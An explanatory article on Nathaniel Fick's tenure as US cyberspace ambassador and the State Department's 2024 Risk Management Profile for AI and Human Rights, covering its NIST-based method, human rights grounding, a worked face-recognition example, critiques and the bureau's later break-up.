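# Nathaniel Fick, human rights and the US State Department's guidance on AI risk

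## Fick's office and the origins of the guidance

Nathaniel C. Fick was the first US Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, serving from September 2022 to January 2025. He led the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which handled American diplomacy on cybersecurity, telecommunications and new technology. On July 25, 2024, the bureau published the department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Profile is non-binding guidance for governments, companies and civil society groups on how to keep the AI they build or use from harming people's rights. It combines a technical method for managing AI risks with international human rights law and principles, two areas that had developed mostly separately.

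### The ambassador and the bureau

Little in Fick's earlier career involved human rights law. *Nathaniel C. Fick*, a biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, describes a classics graduate who became a Marine Corps infantry and reconnaissance officer, served in combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, and wrote a bestselling book about it, *One Bullet Away*. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. He was then chief executive of the cybersecurity software company Endgame until Elastic, a larger software firm, bought it in 2019. He took the oath as ambassador on September 21, 2022.

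The bureau was then five months old and had opened after a long argument over how wide its remit should be. Latesha Love-Grayer, a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later recounted that history to a House subcommittee in *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025). In January 2019, members of Congress proposed an office that would bring together cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. Five months later the department announced a narrower plan, for a bureau concerned with cyberspace security and the security side of emerging technologies. The bureau that opened in April 2022 had the wider remit. Under the department's 2019 plan, a document on AI and human rights would not obviously have fallen within the bureau's remit.

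In April 2023, Fick told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) that his bureau worked on cybersecurity, digital policy and emerging technology. Digital policy covered internet infrastructure (cables, data centres, satellites and wireless networks), and emerging technology included AI, quantum science and biotechnology. The bureau also had an office of digital freedom, and Fick wanted its work to inform all three areas, so that policy would be "rooted in a foundation of rights and values".

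Fick reported to Wendy Sherman, then Deputy Secretary of State and the department's second-ranking official. He described this high position as a way to build something inside a large bureaucracy that would outlast him, since any political appointee is, in his word, a "short-timer". The Foreign Service (the corps of professional diplomats) began to give its officers formal credit for technology postings, and Fick set a goal of placing a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy by the end of 2024. The bureau had a small budget, which Love-Grayer put at about $24 million in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with 108 positions.

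Fick's bureau shared both of the Profile's subjects, human rights and AI, with other parts of the State Department. The Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor already promoted internet freedom and paid for civil society projects abroad, and Love-Grayer noted that it and the digital freedom office covered similar ground, such as free speech online. In January 2023, the department created a Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, who reported directly to the Secretary and led the department's AI strategy. Fick's officials acknowledged some overlap with the envoy. Fick's bureau did, however, bring technology policy and human rights policy together under one head, and the Profile is largely an attempt to help specialists in the two fields understand each other.

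### A method for managing risk

The technical half of the Profile comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In January 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST framework), a voluntary method for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. The framework has four functions.

Govern means setting up the rules, responsibilities and training that the other functions depend on. Map means working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could hurt, then making an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Measure means testing and monitoring the risks identified under Map, using numbers where possible and qualitative judgement otherwise. Manage means ranking those risks, putting money and staff into the worst of them, and planning how to respond when something goes wrong. NIST expects organisations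 to keep testing systems after release and to revise their priorities as conditions change.

Each function breaks down into categories and then into numbered subcategories, which are specific tasks or outcomes. For example, Govern 1.7 concerns the safe retirement of AI systems, Map 5.1 the likelihood and size of each impact, Measure 2.10 privacy, and Measure 2.11 fairness and bias. Because the subcategories are numbered, an auditor in one country and an engineer in another can both refer to Map 5.1 and mean the same thing.

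A "profile", in NIST's vocabulary, applies this general list to a particular setting or kind of risk. Some profiles cover a single use of AI, while cross-sectoral profiles cover risks or activities found in many industries, such as using large language models or buying cloud services. The State Department classed its Profile as cross-sectoral. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page has a notice about the Profile next to NIST's own profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), which came out a day after the State Department's.

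Govern calls for an organisation to align its work with "societal values, organizational values, and legal requirements", but doesn't specify what those values are. An interior ministry that values public order above privacy could therefore argue that its surveillance system complies. The Profile addresses this by adding a standard from outside the organisation.

### Rights, duties and responsibilities

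That standard starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration lists rights that belong to everyone, including equal protection of the law (Article 7), privacy (Article 12), freedom of expression (Article 19) and freedom of peaceful assembly and association (Article 20). It is not a treaty, but two covenants adopted in 1966 made most of its rights binding on the states that ratify them.

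These obligations fall on governments, but private companies build much of the world's AI. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the UN Guiding Principles), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, address this gap by giving states and companies different roles. States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuse, including abuse by businesses, through legislation, regulation and the courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, which means that they should avoid infringing them and should address any harm in which they are involved. The terms are deliberately different because a state's duty rests on international law, whereas a company's responsibility is a standard of expected conduct that courts can enforce only where national law allows it.

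Companies meet this responsibility through human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which they assess the actual and possible effects of their business on people's rights, act to prevent or reduce harm, track whether the response worked, and account for the harm. A company that cannot do everything at once starts with the most serious harms. It should also give people it has harmed a way to obtain a remedy. The process is similar enough to the NIST cycle that combining them is reasonable. However, corporate risk management also covers dangers to a firm's finances and reputation, while due diligence is about harm to other people, whether or not the firm suffers for it.

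How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), the proceedings of a symposium, explains that assessors look at attribution (how closely the company is connected to the harm) and leverage (how much power it has to change things). Suppose a company sells face recognition software to a foreign police force. That country's government has a duty to make its police follow human rights law. The company makes no arrests, but the sale links its product to them. Before selling, the company should find out who will use the software and for what. If the answers suggest the police may abuse it, the company should use its leverage by setting contract terms or refusing the sale.

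Fick preferred to build on existing law of this kind. He told the Defense Writers Group that Russia and China would love to start afresh on human rights rules for the digital world, but that the United States would begin with the rules it already had.

### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 11 covers American leadership abroad, and clause 11(c)(i) comes closest to the Profile. According to the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of State and the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had 365 days to publish an "AI in Global Development Playbook", in coordination with the Secretary of Commerce acting through NIST's director. The Playbook, due by October 29, 2024, was to adapt the NIST framework to the "social, technical,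 economic, governance, human rights, and security conditions" of other countries.

So the clause orders a different document, in which human rights are one of six concerns. Accounts of the Profile's origin tend to obscure this difference. While the guidance was still in preparation, Daniel Castro, who writes on technology policy, wrote in *State Department Risks Overlooking Potential of AI For Human Rights* that the order directed the department to develop guidance on human rights risks from AI. Section 11 contains no such instruction. A direct instruction would probably have resembled section 4.1 of the same order, which explicitly required NIST to produce a generative AI companion to its framework within 270 days.

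The Profile is still linked to the order. In January 2024 USAID and the State Department asked the public for help with the Playbook. Their notice, USAID's *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), included a question on how to ensure respect for human rights within a risk-based approach to AI, which is more or less the Profile's subject. The Profile appeared 269 days after the order. The next day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) listed it among the work that agencies had completed following the order, and credited the State Department with developing it in close coordination with NIST and USAID, the same agencies that clause 11(c)(i) names. The State Department was more careful, and its first note calls the Profile "complementary to" the order and several other initiatives. The note adds that USAID would release separate guidance for international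 development.

Most likely, the order provided the occasion, partners and method for the guidance, and the department chose to give human rights a separate document. This distinction took on some practical importance in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order and, in a second order (Federal Register, 2025), told officials to review all actions taken under the revoked one.

### The break-up of the bureau

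Fick left office on January 20, 2025, and Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, became acting head. On April 22 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that would close 132 offices and cut about 15% of the department's domestic staff. The bureau moved from under the Deputy Secretary to the department's economic growth office, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*. Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first recommended the bureau, objected that a mainly economic focus would contradict the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, which set out the bureau's responsibilities. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that security issues would get less attention in an economic office.

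The layoffs followed on July 11, 2025. Cybersecurity Dive, citing mostly anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that the department dismissed nine to 11 of the bureau's staff and removed Bachus. The department also divided the bureau's four units.

| Unit | Work | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Responses to cyberattacks, norms for states | Moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats |
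| International Information and Communications Policy | Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | Stayed in the bureau |
| Strategy, Programs, and Communications | Planning, public relations, foreign cyber aid | The aid team stayed; the rest joined the staff of the Under Secretary for economic growth |
| Coordinator for Digital Freedom | Human rights and internet freedom | Effectively closed; many staff went to the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy |

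A department spokesperson defended the reorganisation as a whole and said many of the eliminated offices were outdated, had strayed from their original purpose or were "simply duplicative". The charge of duplication has some basis for the digital freedom office, since Love-Grayer had described an overlap with the human rights bureau. But if duplication was the reason, the office's staff would naturally have moved to that bureau, and many of them went to public diplomacy instead. The office also had few public defenders. The critics whom the two outlets quoted talked about hacking, alliances and turf wars, and hardly about human rights. At the same time, the department dismissed all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office, the other centre of its AI diplomacy.

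Fick's post stayed empty for more than 18 months. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, until then a senior official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy. The Congressional Record (2026) gives Cassady the same title as Fick. The vote was 51–47, but it covered a package of about 70 nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Cassady. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* that the reorganisation had split the old bureau into three entities and that Cassady's purview was "not entirely clear".

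## Fick's argument for AI governance based on values

Fick explained his thinking on AI governance at length twice, in a briefing for defence reporters on April 12, 2023, and at a Senate hearing on November 15, 2023. He argued that AI would spread regardless of what the United States did, so Washington should agree on rules with as many countries as possible while it was still ahead, and should base them on existing human rights law. He also wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, an aim that is sometimes in tension with the rest of his argument.

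### Rules before the technology spreads

At the Defense Writers Group briefing, a reporter asked whether AI was helping cyberattackers more than defenders. Fick answered more broadly that AI differs from every other emerging technology because it helps people make more of it. He said a capable AI system helps its owners build a more capable one, whereas a great new firewall does not help anyone build a better firewall. An early lead in AI therefore compounds, and a country that starts behind may never catch up.

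He added that governments had "a very limited ability to constrain the proliferation of these capabilities". He therefore concluded that the United States should quickly establish norms, meaning shared expectations about behaviour that usually lack legal force. These had to be norms Americans would still accept once other countries had the technology too.

Fick had used this argument before. Around 2010, when the United States had a monopoly on drone technology, he urged it to set norms that it could live with after the monopoly ended. "You can argue whether we did that or not," he told the reporters. When the moderator later remarked that the monopoly was gone and that nobody was in charge of defending the country against drones, Fick called it "a compelling, visceral example of what not to do". The comparison is at best suggestive, because nobody knows whether American rules from 2010 would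 have restrained the countries that acquired drones later, and Fick gave the reporters no case in which a leading country's early restraint had led others to show restraint.

The claim that America's lead in AI compounds also partly conflicts with the drone comparison, which assumes a lead that ends. If the lead kept growing, the country would never face rivals with equal technology and would have little selfish reason to accept limits. Perhaps the leader keeps the newest systems while everyone else gets last year's. That would still threaten human rights, since an interior ministry can identify faces in a crowd without the world's best model. The case for early rules therefore depends mainly on the spread of AI, and it would hold even if Fick were wrong about compounding.

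Fick's claim about compounding is that AI speeds up AI research and that the benefit stays with whoever is ahead. The first part can be true without the second, because a rival can steal designs, hire researchers or buy the same chips. Fick himself described how a lead in wireless networks disappeared. In 1993, he said, the United States, South Korea and Western Europe had an advantage that felt unassailable, but China overtook them through stolen intellectual property and subsidies for the equipment maker Huawei. Fick would presumably reply that AI is different because it can be used to develop its successor. But theft and subsidies can help rivals catch up in AI too, and at the November hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), he accepted that theft threatened America's most advanced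 AI systems.

Hardware is another way to close the gap. At an April 2026 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2026), Senator Jeanne Shaheen said officials had warned in briefings that selling Nvidia's high-end chips to China would give its industry "a real jumpstart". One senator's summary is limited evidence, but if it is right, America's lead depends on export policy as well as on any feedback inside its laboratories, and the gap could be closed.

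### Existing law and existing bodies

Fick was willing to adjust existing human rights law where new circumstances required it, but not to replace it. Likewise, he thought that two old principles of just war, proportionality and the protection of non-combatants, still applied to cyberwarfare. One reporter pointed out that AI might need its own norms if it was fundamentally different from other technologies. Fick replied that governments were "not starting from zero". He pointed to a White House blueprint for responsible AI, the Pentagon's work on autonomous systems and discussions at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The main task, he said, was to harmonise these efforts.

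That answered only part of the question. A lawyer can use existing law to argue that a face recognition system invades privacy or discriminates, because the rights to privacy and non-discrimination apply whatever tool is used, but the same law gives an engineer little help in deciding what to test or which result should stop a launch.

In November, Fick told senators that four efforts to govern AI had come together within about ten days: a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of large democracies, Executive Order 14110, the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. He hoped to combine them in one framework, but he objected to much of the AI Act as it then stood. He said its drafters had started before the release of ChatGPT, and companies complained that it protected intellectual property poorly and would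 deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe.

He also complained that the draft would make it harder for American and European police and border agencies to cooperate on facial recognition. This objection is awkward for someone who wanted rights at the centre of AI policy. In a written question after the same hearing, Senator Ben Cardin cited China's use of facial recognition to repress Uyghurs and Tibetans. A border check in a country with independent courts differs from that, but two governments that both endorse the right to privacy can still disagree about how far police should use facial recognition.

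### Why Fick opposed a club of democracies

Researchers and commentators had proposed a new alliance of "techno-democracies", a T-12 or T-15, to coordinate technology policy. Fick told the defence reporters that the idea was simple and appealing, but he opposed it because it would always raise the question of who was in and who was out. He said that historically unaligned countries, and small states "in the shadow" of China, needed room to side with Washington on a particular issue without appearing to choose a camp. He added that he knew from having two daughters in middle school that "my way or the highway" did not work.

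Fick also objected to new bodies on bureaucratic grounds, arguing that governments are good at creating organisations but never close old ones, so each new one takes money and attention. He preferred to bring technology into existing organisations. His example was the Global Forum on Technology, which the United States and Britain had launched inside the OECD's secretariat to get dozens of countries talking about new technologies early, possibly starting with synthetic biology.

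Fick acknowledged the drawbacks of this approach. Broad participation gives rules legitimacy, he said, but usually makes governments slower and sometimes makes the result less effective. He did not claim to know how to make a process broad, fast and effective at once. In practice his department used small groups when it wanted speed. The G7 has fewer members than a T-12 would, and the OECD also restricts its membership, so he seems to have objected mainly to a body that defined itself by opposition to China and Russia. When Senator Todd Young asked in November who would take part in harmonising AI policies, Fick repeated the case for existing organisations and did not name the participants.

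### The Senate testimony

In *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2023) gave the committee three principles for AI diplomacy. The United States should lead with "an affirmative vision" of what technology could do, supported by aid programmes that use AI against problems such as poverty and disease. It should work with partners, since no country could do this alone. It should also recognise that "a determined and well-resourced set of adversaries" was promoting authoritarian methods and would fill any gap the United States left.

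He also wrote that "rights-respecting states" must keep their competitive advantage. This reflected his view that national power increasingly comes from technological innovation, which leads to economic output and military strength. If the countries that lead in AI shape how the rest of the world uses it, it matters whether those countries respect rights. But leading in AI is not enough to protect rights. An American company that sells face recognition software to an abusive foreign police force adds to its country's competitive advantage while harming people's rights.

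The wish to stay ahead also explains why Fick preferred light rules at first. He defended the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies, saying that "voluntary equals innovation" and speed. He called the commitments a first step and told Senator John Barrasso that appropriate regulation had a role, but that the health of the innovation economy had to be the "North Star".

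The senators were more interested in countries that would ignore the rules. When Cardin asked what would restrain them, Fick said America should move faster than its competitors, use export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them, and build a broad coalition around norms of responsible behaviour. He argued that the coalition would give others "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to call out a government that broke those norms.

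Senator James Risch doubted that China or Russia would ever comply against their own interest. Fick did not really disagree, saying that controlling access to AI was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". He argued that if a poor and isolated North Korea could build nuclear weapons, sophisticated software would be a lot easier. Senator Robert Menendez then asked how anyone would enforce limits on AI in nuclear weapons, and Fick referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

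In April, Fick had already given the reporters an example of how little a signature can mean. After more than 20 years of work, every UN member state had endorsed a set of voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. He called this a stunning achievement but conceded that America's adversaries usually paid little attention to such norms, even those they had endorsed. The department was more hopeful in written answers to the Senate, printed under Fick's name, arguing that China's endorsement of the Bletchley declaration helped to align international norms with American interests. Fick's spoken view is more convincing. Such norms probably do little to restrain the governments that most need restraining, so their value depends on whether other countries will join in criticising violations.

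### Rights and rivalry

Many of those countries are the unaligned states that Fick wanted to attract, and they have reason to be wary. If American officials present human rights as part of a contest with China, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia may well conclude that it is being recruited against China.

Fick saw this danger early. CircleID's *Biden’s Cyberspace Ambassador Urges Americans to Tone Down the Anti-China and Anti-Russia* (2023) reports that at a German Marshall Fund event in February 2023, he urged Americans to soften their tough talk on technology because it did not resonate with middle-ground states. His alternative was the "affirmative vision" he later described to the Senate. Much of his Senate statement was still about adversaries and competition. He was addressing senators who cared about China, but foreign diplomats could also read the statement.

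A better defence is that these rights are international rather than American. The State Department made this argument in the Profile, which recommends human rights as an "internationally recognized, universally applicable" basis for judging technology. The standard is credible partly because other countries can hold the United States to it as well as China.

The unaligned states also wanted access to AI. The department conceded in its written answers that China won support in developing countries merely by promising access, even though its offer remained "nebulous". By August 2024 Fick was stressing access too, telling The Washington Times (2024) that there would be "massive and well-funded backlash" across the developing world if those countries did not quickly get a fair share of AI's benefits. He was preparing a meeting at the UN with American AI companies to discuss uses such as weather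 forecasting, farming and medical diagnosis. The department had announced modest sums. In the written answers it expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years, or about $1.5 million a year, on promoting responsible AI use and governance worldwide.

Fick said in April 2023 that the United States would have to "live by what we say", but its own government made this difficult. In autumn 2023 the US Trade Representative stopped supporting proposed trade rules that would have protected the free flow of data across borders. Senator Chris Van Hollen argued that the decision helped authoritarian governments spy on their people. Asked whether anyone had consulted him, Fick said he had read about it in the press. The written answers also acknowledged that the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law was "a key challenge" when American diplomats asked other countries for commitments on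 data.

### Cassady's version

Adam Cassady, then the nominee for Fick's old post, appeared before the same Senate committee on April 16, 2026. In *Statement of Adam Cassady*, Cassady (2026) agreed with Fick that technological leadership brings power, that competitors want to write the world's standards, and that the United States needs partners to stop them. He also wanted those standards to reflect values, but he named "democratic values and free enterprise principles" and did not use the words "human rights" anywhere in the statement. He listed free speech and limited, predictable regulation among the conditions for American success, and he wanted coalitions of "trusted partners".

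This difference may be smaller than it seems, because Cassady's statement was less than half as long as Fick's, Fick's used the phrase "human rights" only twice, and free speech is a human right. Fick, too, made innovation his "North Star". The difference matters most for countries that are not traditional US partners. Any government can invoke the Universal Declaration against another, including the United States, whereas free enterprise is an economic preference that many governments do not share. Unlike Fick's statement, Cassady's did not appeal to middle-ground states. When Shaheen asked whether Nvidia's advanced chips should go to China, Cassady said that he did not yet have a strong view.

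### Fick's later remarks and the Profile

Fick continued to put innovation first, but his doubts about export controls and technology companies became more visible. In the August 2024 interview he questioned how effective export controls could be in the long run, since talented people live all over the world, and said that nobody wins a race for long "by kneecapping your opponent". On November 12, 2025, ten months after leaving office, he spoke at Dartmouth College, his old university, where an audience member asked about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025), in The Dartmouth, reports that Fick said the power of technology companies left him "a little queasy" because the private economy lacked the checks and balances of the political system. As an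 official two years earlier, he had defended voluntary commitments, though he had never presented them as sufficient.

His opinion of the Profile is harder to find. The Washington Times interviewed him five weeks after his bureau published it, but neither that article nor the student newspaper's report of his Dartmouth talk mentions it. He may well have discussed it elsewhere. The closest available statement is a written answer from the 2023 hearing, in which the department told Senator Brian Schatz what guardrails AI needed if it was to strengthen democracy. The department recommended assessing a system's impact, testing it in realistic conditions, looking for discrimination against particular groups, monitoring it after release, and giving the people it affects a way to seek redress. Each of these measures has a counterpart in the NIST framework or in human rights due diligence, the two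 methods behind the Profile.

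## The 2024 Profile on AI and human rights

In the Profile, the State Department gave three reasons for judging AI by its effects on human rights. First, these rights apply everywhere and already give countries a shared language. Second, they concern companies as well as governments, through the UN Guiding Principles. Third, many of the harms people fear from AI, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance, are human rights harms.

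The department cited a US-sponsored resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), to show that the standard is universal. The resolution calls on countries to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024, so no government went on record against it. But governments could easily agree to it because it isn't binding and leaves out military AI.

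The point about companies is more persuasive because it identifies a practical gap. According to the department, there was too little guidance on human rights due diligence for AI, and AI frameworks drew little on the work of due diligence specialists. But the overlap between AI risks and human rights shows only that human rights are relevant. Consumer law and product safety law cover some of the same harms, so the overlap does little to support the department's claim that human rights are "uniquely well-placed" to be the standard.

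The Profile focuses on privacy, equal protection and non-discrimination, freedom of expression, and freedom of peaceful assembly and association. The department chose these rights after consulting outside groups and called them illustrative. That caveat matters because, under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should assess their impact against all internationally recognised rights. The assessors who spoke at the National Academies symposium start with a list of 31 rights, then narrow it. Their list includes freedom from arbitrary arrest, which the Profile doesn't single out, although it describes wrongful arrest as a harm.

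Those harms appear in a table that follows an AI system from planning to daily operation. In shortened form:

| Stage | Example of a lapse or misuse | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Designers ignore foreseeable uses beyond the intended one, or deliberately build a tool for unlawful surveillance | Someone uses a vehicle-tracking system for harassment; police make wrongful arrests |
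| Collect and process data | Developers use data without people's knowledge, or data that represents some groups badly | Higher error rates for those groups; unjustified refusals of welfare or credit |
| Build and test | Developers protect personal data poorly or miss biased and invented outputs; staff act on outputs without checking them | The model reveals private facts; a bad translation damages an asylum claim |
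| Deploy and use | An organisation releases a model with earlier problems unfixed, or users get around its safeguards | Sexual images made without consent; censorship; disinformation that silences journalists |
| Operate and monitor | The organisation gives people no way to report errors | Unjust decisions recur and victims get no remedy |

The table includes both carelessness and deliberate abuse, but a risk management method mostly helps with carelessness. The Profile can help a company that didn't realise its training data was skewed, but it is less useful when an interior ministry knowingly pursues unlawful surveillance.

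### An invented example

In a hypothetical trial, a city uses face recognition cameras in its railway stations to find people wanted by the police. The cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people, and the system correctly flags 90 of them. One group of residents accounts for 800,000 scans and has a false-match rate of 0.05%, which produces about 400 false alarms. Another group accounts for the other 200,000 scans and has a rate of 0.3%, which produces about 600. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system wrongly flags only one face in a thousand, but only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 alerts sent to the police are correct, and the second group accounts for 60% of the false alarms with a fifth of the scans.

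The Profile's actions are recommendations. If the city chose to follow them, under Govern it would set up human rights due diligence and a privacy assessment (Govern 1.4), preferably before signing a contract. It would also plan how to shut the system down (Govern 1.7). The department added to NIST's wording that this plan should cover cases where feedback shows unacceptable effects on rights or safety. The city would probably have to name an official with the power to turn off the cameras and decide what happens to the stored images.

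Map requires more of the city, which has to state a purpose that is "well-specified and finite" (Map 1.1 and 3.3). "Finding people wanted for violent crimes, for six months" would meet this requirement, while "improving public safety" would not. The narrower purpose would also make it harder for the police to add protesters to the list later. The city then weighs the benefits (Map 3.1) against the costs (Map 3.2), using numbers where it can. It should also show that the system is better on balance than alternatives that pose less risk to human rights, including methods without AI. If detectives would have found 70 of the 90 people anyway by visiting their homes and workplaces, for example, the cameras add only 20 arrests, with 50 false alarms for each.

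For Measure, the city needs indicators that capture errors and effects on individuals, groups and society (Measure 1.1). An average false-match rate would hide that people in the smaller group are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Correcting this bias would help, but even if engineers got the smaller group's rate down to 0.05%, the police would still receive about 500 false alarms alongside 90 correct ones, so only about 15% of alerts would be right. Error rates also don't measure how many people stay away from a demonstration because of the cameras, so the city would need qualitative evidence too, such as interviews (Measure 3.2). The Profile recommends regular checks in consultation with affected people and with internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or" independent assessors (Measure 1.3). The "and/or" seems to let the city use only its own staff as its experts.

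Manage covers what the city does about the problems it finds. The city ranks them (Manage 1.2) and puts the most important human rights risks among its priorities (Manage 1.3). For example, it might require an officer to compare the photographs and check a person's identity before detaining anyone. It should also open an office where people can seek redress (Manage 4.1) and tell the public about errors that may affect rights (Manage 4.3). Redress is difficult because a person stopped on a station platform may never learn that software picked them out. A United Nations guide to the UN Guiding Principles advises companies to run complaint systems that people know about and trust, and that take complaints before a problem becomes a human rights abuse. If the city followed this advice, it would have to tell people why its officers had stopped them.

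The city could do all of this conscientiously and still not know whether to keep the cameras, because the Profile doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of correct alerts. One city council could decide that 8% is good enough, and another could remove the cameras based on the same figures.

### Net benefit, undue risk and severity

The net benefit test is the part of the Profile that is hardest to reconcile with human rights. A right is supposed to protect a person even when overriding it would bring a net benefit, but if the city adds up gains and losses, catching 90 wanted people may well outweigh 1,000 mostly brief mistakes. The United Nations principles include a related rule for companies, under which activities that promote human rights do not "offset" a failure to respect them elsewhere. The rule concerns a company's extra good works rather than the benefits of the product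 itself, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to be wary of just weighing total gains against total losses.

In a note, the department traced the test to M-24-10, a memo on federal agencies' own use of AI. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required those agencies to follow minimum practices when their AI affected people's rights or safety. Weighing net benefit makes sense for an agency deciding whether a tool is worth having, but human rights law sets a different standard. It prohibits torture whatever the benefit, and it lets governments limit some other rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly, only when the limit has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate.

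The comparison with alternatives brings the Profile closer to that legal test, since the cameras are hardly necessary if ordinary police work would find the same people. The Profile is probably best read as requiring a system to have a net benefit and also comply with human rights law. This reading fits both the Profile's stated aim of using AI consistently with human rights and the UN wording that the department quoted. However, the department didn't say how the two requirements relate, and a city that wanted permission for its cameras could treat the net benefit as enough.

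The term "undue" risk causes a similar difficulty. Under Manage 1.3, the risks that remain after an organisation has acted should not include undue risks to human rights. Neither the Profile nor the UN resolution defines "undue", though the word implies that some risk is acceptable. One reasonable interpretation is that a risk is undue if the organisation could reduce it at reasonable cost, or if the harm would be grave and hard to reverse. By that standard, the gap between the two groups in the example is undue as long as the city could fix it. Whether it is undue to scan nearly a million people who are not wanted for anything is a political and legal judgement, on which the Profile offers little guidance.

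The advice on ranking risks also departs somewhat from the UN Guiding Principles. Manage 1.2 tells organisations to set priorities by likelihood, impact and "available resources or methods". Under the UN principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can put it right. Considering likelihood as well is reasonable, since the assessors at the National Academies symposium also ranked risks by severity and likelihood, as do the OECD guidelines that the department quoted. Letting resources affect the ranking is more troubling, since a company can then move a severe harm down the list because it is expensive to prevent. The UN principles let small companies use simpler procedures, but still call for measures that match severe harm, whatever the company's size. The Profile partly makes up for this under Manage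 1.3 by giving important human rights risks high priority. An organisation following both pieces of advice would rank the harm first and then work out how to pay for preventing it.

### Enforcement and the cost of not using AI

Less than a month after the Profile's publication, the cybersecurity specialist Jeffrey Wells objected in *A Critical Look at the State Department's Risk Management Profile* (2024) that the guidelines were "mere rhetoric" without enforcement. He argued that profit-seeking companies might find human rights standards burdensome unless they faced significant incentives or penalties, and he wanted monitoring systems and international enforcement bodies. He also asked for more detail on how to find and reduce bias.

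This criticism partly misses the document's purpose. The department described the Profile as non-binding and meant it to give engineers, policymakers and civil society a common language, which doesn't require penalties. But Wells was right about incentives. The organisations most likely to follow the Profile voluntarily are those that already care about human rights, and they probably cause less of the harm. Governments could have given it more force by writing its actions into contracts, grants or laws, though its wording would have made that difficult. It lists examples of actions without criteria for judging the results, so an inspector could check whether the invented city had held a consultation but not whether its cameras were acceptable. Wells's point about bias is also fair, if overstated. The Profile recommends training staff to detect bias (Govern 2.2) and consulting diverse teams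 (Map 1.2), but it doesn't explain how to run a bias test.

Castro, by contrast, argued while the department was still preparing the guidance that in many cases the greatest threat to human rights was failing to use AI. AI could, for instance, find signs of forced labour in satellite images or replace biased human decisions with less biased ones. He wanted the department to put such uses first, and he thought keeping AI from repressive governments would become "a fool's errand" as the technology spread.

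The finished Profile is closer to this view than its title suggests. It recommends seeking the greatest possible benefit for people and weighing the likelihood and size of benefits to human rights as well as harms, with identifying forced labour and reducing human bias as examples. It is unclear whether Castro influenced the text, since NIST's framework already covered benefits. His main request, though, was for the department to treat delay as a risk in its own right, and the Profile tends to put the burden of proof on those who want to use AI. They have to show that a system is better than less risky alternatives, while nobody has to justify carrying on without AI. That seems right for cameras in a station, where mistakes affect people who never agreed to take the risk, but less obviously right for a tool that detects forced labour, where delay may leave victims undiscovered.

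### Armed conflict

In a September 19 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), Senators Peter Welch and Richard Durbin called the Profile a critical first step and urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to consider applying it to armed conflict and expanding it if necessary. They cited the use of AI in targeting systems during the war between Israel and Hamas. They asked what the department would do next to evaluate AI in armed conflict and reduce harm to civilians, and requested answers by October 21.

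The Profile mentions armed conflict only once, in a short example under Map 5.1, which notes that conflict settings can create different risks. It doesn't discuss international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war. A copy of the State Department web page printed on January 13, 2025, a week before Fick left office, still had only that one reference. Expanding the text properly would have taken a lot of work, because an army can't consult the people it is about to bomb, and comparing the expected military advantage of an attack with the harm to civilians is different from a city's assessment of its cameras.

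### A treaty with the same aims

Two weeks before the senators wrote, the United States signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which would turn many of the same ideas into legal duties. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In its statement on the signing, the U.S. Department of State (2024) praised the treaty for setting out minimum risk management practices and a shared baseline for governments' use of AI.

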